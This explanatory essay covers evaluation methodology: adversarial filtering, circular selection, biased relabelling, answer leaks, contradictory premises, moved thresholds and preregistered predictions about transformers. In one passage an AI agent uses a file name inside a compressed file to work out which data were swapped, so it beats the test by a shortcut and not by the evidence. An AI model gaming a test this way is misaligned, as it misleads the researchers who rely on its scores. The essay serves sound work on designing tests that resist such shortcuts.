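Such a fall could mean that the model had been relying on those biases, or that the filter collected items that are hard for other reasons. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues filtered four language tests with AFLite, taking the activations from each of 18 models in turn. In one of the tests, MNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most models scored between 80 and 90 per cent on the full set, but none scored above 45 per cent after it was filtered with one of the strongest models. Guessing would give about 33 per cent.

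The filtered scores were also poor for comparing models. On MNLI they all fell between about 35 and 45 per cent, so a few items could change a model's rank. The order also depended on which model had done the filtering, and a model scored much lower when it shared its original training with the model that did the filtering. On two tests of common sense that were already harder for the models, the stronger models still tended to score higher. Phang and colleagues warn against trusting comparisons based on adversarial filtering, though they don't reject the method.

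They also found that AFLite keeps a disproportionate number of items whose labels people disagree about. Suppose 50 of 1,000 two-choice items have the wrong label. A good baseline gives the true answer to all 50 of these, which are marked as errors, and to all but 50 of the rest. Keeping only the items it was marked wrong on leaves 100, half of them mislabelled. A model that understands everything would score 50 per cent on these. The claim that a model has the concept and the hypothesis that it is guessing now predict the same score, whereas on the original set they predicted 95 and 50 per cent.

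Scoring guesses and the reverse of the baseline exposes the first problem with filtered items, and having people relabel the kept items exposes the second. Even without filtering, a baseline can do worse than guessing. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, studied harnesses, meaning the prompts, settings and answer-reading programs around an unchanged model. The language model Qwen3-14B got 20.3 per cent right on questions about ageing and longevity, where the best fixed answer gets 53.9 per cent. An automatic search then found two harnesses that raised the model's score to 54.0 and 54.5 per cent, but neither score was detectably above what a fixed answer would get. With these harnesses, the model answered "Yes" to 94.6 and 98.2 per cent of the questions about mortality.

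### Choosing and testing on the same data

Researchers often filter neurons, layers or prompts by their results, which is a sensible way to find the most promising ones. But using those same results again as evidence for the chosen ones is a mistake, which neuroscientists call circular analysis.

Suppose a researcher checks 1,000 neurons against the 20 films with two cups, and none of the neurons carries information about the ball. By chance, about 21 of them will still match the right cup in at least 15 films. If the researcher keeps only those, their average accuracy will be about 77 per cent on the same films and about 50 per cent on new ones. The null hypothesis is true of every neuron, but after the selection it no longer predicts 50 per cent on the old films, so comparing the result with 50 per cent would almost certainly lead the researcher to reject it wrongly.

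The same thing happens when a program repeatedly changes a prompt and keeps each change that improves the score. Xu and Chen cite work by Hu and Tang in which a program that used only 16 items to choose changes ended with a score 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on new ones. With 256 items, the gap was far smaller.

The remedy is to choose what to test using some of the data, then test it on the rest. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* did this for its autoencoder features, using 60 per cent of the text to train the autoencoders, 20 per cent to label and choose features, and the last 20 per cent to measure the effect of removing them. Choosing the 150 most enriched features guaranteed that they would all pass the enrichment test, so only the ablation results, which came from separate text, were a finding.

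### Changing labels after a failure

Correcting wrong test labels is good practice, but correcting only the ones that count against the model inflates its score. Suppose 10 of 100 two-choice items have the wrong label. A model that guesses agrees with about 45 of the 90 correct labels and 5 of the 10 wrong ones, for a score of 50. If the researcher reviews only the items the model got wrong, five labels change in its favour and the score rises to 55. Reviewing all 100 items would also correct the five wrong labels that the model matched by luck, leaving the score at 50.

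This bias is small when few labels are wrong, but it grows if the researcher has some freedom to decide what counts as correct. In the extreme case, the researcher counts whatever the model answered as correct, and every model scores 100 per cent. Nanda and colleagues' change from "black" to "mine" in Othello was safer because they relabelled every square by one simple rule, and a new editing experiment could have contradicted the new labels.

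*SciCode-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of a scientific coding benchmark, used a more careful process. It reviewed all the test problems, not just those that models had failed. It logged each change with its old value, new value and reason, and a second expert checked each approved fix. Some fixes failed this check. In one problem, a fix led to another audit and then to new tests for six later steps. With such a log, anyone can rescore an old baseline and see whether the corrections helped it as much as they helped the favoured model.

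### Added context that reveals the answer

A model often fails a test because the question leaves something out. Adding the missing information makes the test fairer, unless it also lets the model answer correctly without having the concept. For example, if a researcher clarifies a false-belief story by adding that Sam "has only the label to go by", the story no longer tests whether the model can work out what Sam knows.

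*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) tested whether language models that can solve each step of a mathematics problem can also combine the steps. To repair faulty sets of steps, the researchers had new ones generated, each ending with a step that combined the others and so had the same answer as the whole problem. One condition gave the model the answers to all the steps. For all 47 sets repaired this way, that included the final answer, so a model that merely copied it would have succeeded. The researchers found this by comparing the answers automatically, and then wrote a stricter rule. No step may have the final answer or a trivial variation of it as its answer, and the steps must leave the model with more to do than final formatting.

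Replication doesn't necessarily reveal a leak. In the case that prompted Xu and Chen's studies, a program sent each question to a model along with the reference answer, disguised as something the model had said earlier. A gain from a new harness held up on a second set of questions, which had the same fault. Inspecting the inputs, running simple baselines and counting the tokens sent exposed the leak.

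Sometimes supplying the missing information would give away the answer. This happens in coding benchmarks when tests check for something that the task description doesn't mention. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired 119 such tasks and discarded 22. It discarded a task if the test only checked how the reference solution happened to be written, because describing that would have given the solution away. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) follows the same principle and first checks whether the test is at fault. If it had checked the task description first, it would have turned every unreasonable test into a clearly specified task that required reproducing a particular implementation rather than fixing a bug.

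A leak can also come from outside the text. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes biological data sets that researchers altered in known ways to see whether AI agents would follow the evidence. During development, one agent used a file name stored inside a compressed file to work out which data had been swapped. The researchers now pass every version, including the original, through the same program before giving it to an agent. A simple way to check a rewritten story or question is to give a model only the added material and the possible answers. If the model does better than guessing, the addition contains a clue.

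### Repairs that make every answer correct

A more extreme failure occurs when the added assumptions contradict one another. In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so a proof from contradictory assumptions is no evidence that its conclusion is true. A system using such assumptions will "confirm" whichever statement it tries to prove first.

*Prove What You Can* (2026) gives counts for a system that labels a hypothesis true, false or uncertain given some premises. The system translates the text into logic, and a repair step can change the label if it finds a proof. Of 378 changed labels, 69 came from premises that contradicted one another. Contradictory premises can prove both a hypothesis and its opposite, and the system tried to prove the hypothesis first, so all 69 labels became "true".

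| Premises | Labels changed | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 309 | 299 | 10 |
| Contradictory | 69 | 28 | 41 |

The 28 changes in the second row were correct by luck, since the right label happened to be "true". But they raised the score, which gives a researcher an incentive not to fix the fault. On one of the three data sets, refusing to change labels when the premises were contradictory would have made 96.4 per cent of the changes correct but lowered overall accuracy by 1.5 points.

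The same fault occurs in benchmarks for programs that prove theorems. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a mathematical olympiad problem whose translation into formal language had assumptions that nothing could satisfy, so a model could prove it without doing the mathematics. The software that checks whether a statement is well formed can't detect this kind of error. The benchmark's creators have since corrected the problem.

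One way to check a proof's assumptions is to replace its conclusion with a meaningless one and see whether the proof still works. If it does, the assumptions are probably contradictory. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) uses this method. A researcher can check a test of a concept in a similar way, by replacing the question with one the model has no basis for answering and seeing whether the model still passes.

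However, automatic checks miss most errors. *ProofPatch* (2026) tested several checks on formal statements, some of which didn't match the original mathematics. When it counted only counterexamples and contradictory assumptions, the checks flagged 47 statements, two of them wrongly, and caught only 5 to 8 per cent of the unfaithful statements. Most of the unfaithful statements they missed were true and consistent but didn't say what the original said, which only someone who read the original text could notice.

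### Subtracting what a baseline could use

If a probe might be detecting position instead of the property, a researcher can subtract what a position baseline predicts and test the probe on what remains. That baseline then scores zero by construction, so beating it refutes the position hypothesis only if the subtraction removed everything position could predict.

Suppose a property takes the values 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 at positions 1 to 5. The best straight line through these points predicts −1, 5, 11, 17 and 23. Subtracting these predictions leaves remainders of 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2. A straight line can't predict these remainders from position, so the linear baseline scores zero. But position still determines them, so a multilayer probe that detects only position could predict them perfectly. To check whether position explains a probe's score, the researcher can train the strongest available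 predictor on position alone and score it on the remainders, or compare examples at the same position.

Subtracting what another variable predicts from a test's scores can also remove the concept being tested. Children's vocabulary grows with age, so if a researcher subtracts everything that age predicts, a valid vocabulary test may seem to measure very little. A researcher testing a network should apply the same subtraction to a case known to contain the concept. If the test no longer detects the concept there, a low score for the candidate is not evidence that the candidate lacks it.

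*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* avoids some of these problems by removing the evidence from the data rather than from the score. For each question, the researchers choose a reference statistic in advance. They then make three versions of the data, with the relevant evidence scrambled in one, missing in another and reversed in the third. They accept a version only if the statistic, recalculated from every file, changes as intended. Each version has a different correct response, but an agent that repeats what it learned in training instead of following the evidence would give the same answer to all of them.

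### Changing the scoring or the threshold

A strict scoring program might reject "the cup on the left" because it expects "left". The researcher fixes this by accepting any answer that mentions the correct cup. A model that always replies "It could be left or right" now scores 100 per cent, although it scored zero under the old rule. The new rule needs to reject answers that mention both cups, and the easiest way to discover this is to test the rule on a few deliberately useless strategies.

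Rescoring saved answers separates the effect of a new scoring rule from any change in the model. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) ran the same submitted programs against the tests from before and after a repair, using selected coding tasks whose descriptions had not changed. In one example, the old tests had imposed a requirement that was not in the description. In another, they had passed a program that lacked something the description explicitly required. Repairs that can lower a score as well as raise it are more credible than repairs that only raise it.

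A score can also change for a different reason from the one the researcher has in mind. Xu and Chen describe a harness change that raised a small model's score by getting it to produce readable answers. The starting version had produced none for any of 556 questions. Turning off the model's step-by-step reasoning did about as well with less than half the tokens.

Moving the pass mark is tempting because it needs no new program. If the mark is 15 out of 20 films, a guesser passes about 2 per cent of the time. If a model gets 13 right and the researcher lowers the mark to 13, a guesser passes about 13 per cent of the time, so the test rejects a true null hypothesis that often. A researcher who always sets the mark at the score just obtained will reject the null hypothesis every time. There can be a good reason to change the mark, such as finding that people also score only 13, but the model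 then has to meet the new mark on new films.

### Weakening the claim

After a failure, the claim may need to change. "The model tracks the ball" may be too strong, while "the model tracks the ball when the cups don't cross" may be true. This claim is narrower, and it implies that the model should fail when the cups cross. Weakening the claim to "the model is sensitive to where the ball was" instead makes it safer by no longer excluding a rival explanation, since a model that picks the last cup touched could also fit that description.

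One way to tell the two apart is to look for a result that would refute the new claim but not the old claim's rivals. If nobody can name one, the revision has removed the test. A more mundane problem is an incomplete correction. The title of *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, originally included the claim that a second review "does not subtract", meaning that it loses no defects already found. On 13 September 2026 the researchers decided that this turned an observation into a guarantee. They limited the claim in the text to what they had seen in their sample, but left the stronger claim in the title for another five days.

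### Predictions locked before training

Preregistration is meant to expose such changes. Researchers record their predictions and methods in a form they can't quietly alter before collecting the data. A study posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2026 shows what preregistration can do for claims about learned representations. Its author trained small transformers on seven kinds of sequence, including Othello games, Bach's music and flight records, and proposed a rule called the N-criterion. Under this rule, a network's activations contain a feature if and only if predicting the next token requires it.

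The rule fails if the network lacks a useful feature or has a useless one. For two of the seven kinds of sequence, the author used git, which keeps a dated record of changes to files, to publish numerical predictions before generating or downloading the data. The measurement was a probe's accuracy on the trained network minus its accuracy on an untrained one.

The first locked test used paths through mazes on an eight-by-eight grid. To predict the next step, a network needs the current cell and the goal, but not the cell where the path began. The author therefore predicted that a probe for the starting cell would be at most 0.10 more accurate on the trained network than on the untrained one. The probe got about 20 per cent right on the trained network and 5 per cent on the untrained one, a gap of 0.152.

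The author then weakened the hypothesis, proposing that transformers might copy information forward from particular places in the input, such as the starting cell, whether or not it is useful. The author called this effect carry-through. But a useless feature that the network would have to compute should still be absent. This version could also fail, and four days after the first lock, the author committed two new predictions about records of visits to a NASA website in 1995.

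| Feature | Predicted gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Maze: starting cell | at most 0.10 | 0.152 |
| Website: size category of the first request | at least 0.10 | 0.168 |
| Website: running count of large responses | at most 0.10 | 0.291, or 0.220 after controlling for position |

The prediction about the first request succeeded. The one about the running count failed, even after the author controlled for the count rising during a visit. The failure is more convincing because this control, which the author added after locking the plan, could have saved the hypothesis by bringing the gap below 0.10.

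Without the lock, the author could have raised the limit to 0.20 after the maze result, or decided that a maze's starting cell helps predict the next step after all. The public record would have made either change obvious. It also kept a third version of the hypothesis from obscuring the second failure. The author reports that the locked tests do not support the general claim about useful features.

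The lock did not justify the limit of 0.10, the choice of features or the judgement that a feature is unnecessary. A running count of large responses might well help predict the size of the next one. If so, the N-criterion should have predicted that the count would be present, and the test refuted the author's view of web traffic instead. Training a simple predictor with and without the count would help settle whether the count is useful.

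The lock also didn't prevent some generous counting afterwards. The post reports two successes out of two for carry-through, but the maze result suggested the idea, so it can't also be a test of it. That leaves one success, and the prediction wasn't very risky, since transformers are known to pass information forward. The post gives a probability of about 40 per cent to the criticism that carry-through merely restates this.

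The study has not been peer reviewed, and the author relied heavily on an AI system for the code. The models had between 270,000 and 13 million parameters, and the author makes no claim about large language models. The author also had not directly checked how often the networks predicted a valid next step in the two locked cases. The results are modest evidence about transformers, but the study is a good example of testing a hypothesis that could fail.

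Researchers sometimes fix only part of a study in advance. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) set its analysis plan after scoring nine pairs of flawed problems but before another 21 pairs existed, so the plan is a safeguard only for the 21. Xu and Chen did not commit codes identifying the exact inputs before the first run of their fourth study. They therefore presented all of that study's results as descriptive, because readers would otherwise have had to trust them about the inputs.

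### What to do after a rewrite

A lock fixes one version of a test, and the flaws often become visible only once it runs. Researchers then need a way to change the test without losing what it could refute. After each rewrite, they can take these steps:

1. Write down the score that the concept claim, the null hypothesis and guessing each predict on the new version.
2. Run the baselines again, along with a positive control, and compare their scores with the predictions.
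3. Keep some of the original items unchanged, including items on which the hypotheses disagree, and score them separately.
4. Discard the version if the concept claim and the null hypothesis predict the same result.

For the sentences about dogs and cats, step 1 takes a minute. With the 40 awkward sentences removed, understanding and the first-animal rule both predict a score of 100 per cent, so the researcher discards the new version before running any model on it. If only those 40 remain, the predictions are 100 per cent and zero, so the version passes step 4, but beating the baseline of zero is not enough because guessing would score 50 per cent. A program with a reliable account of English grammar could serve as the positive control. If it scores far below 100 per cent, the labels or the sentences are at fault.

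*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) uses a similar form to judge research ideas written by language models. Each proposal must name the smallest test that could decide the matter, a single decisive measurement, the result that would support the hypothesis, and the result that would reject it. When a test is rewritten, it helps to add the reason for the change to the form, so that a later reader can check whether the change matches the reason.

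The reason for rewriting a test should concern the test, not its result. *CogEEGAgent* (2026), a system for analysing recordings of brain activity, builds this into its rules by scoring the number of validity checks an analysis passes separately from the strength of the effect. Repairs have to improve the first score and must not be designed to improve the second. An analysis that finds no effect can therefore be fully valid. *CAM-Bench* (2026), a collection of formal mathematics problems, limits each repair to the defect that a reviewer identified and forbids replacing the task with a similar but easier one. The repaired problem then goes back for another review.

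All this takes time and uses up test items. Suppose a researcher has only 20 films and sets aside half of them to confirm whatever the other half suggests. With 10 films, a model must get at least nine right to reject the hypothesis that it is guessing. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time has a 74 per cent chance of passing this test, compared with 99 per cent for a test that uses all 20 films. Making 10 more films would make up for the loss, which is easy with computer-drawn cups but hard with infants or apes. Rerunning a baseline may also mean training another network.

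There is a strong case for rewriting a test freely before the final version. A first version often contains mistakes that nobody could have foreseen, and a rule against changes would keep them in. Exploration also helps researchers find better hypotheses, and the maze result was useful for that even though it refuted the prediction. Researchers who had to justify every trial change with a full set of controls would try fewer ideas. It makes sense to do step 1 every time, because it takes almost no effort, and to apply steps 2 and 3 in full only to versions whose scores will count as evidence. While exploring, researchers can drop items, try other labels and move thresholds freely, as long as they leave a separate set of items unused until the test is final and report how many versions came before it.
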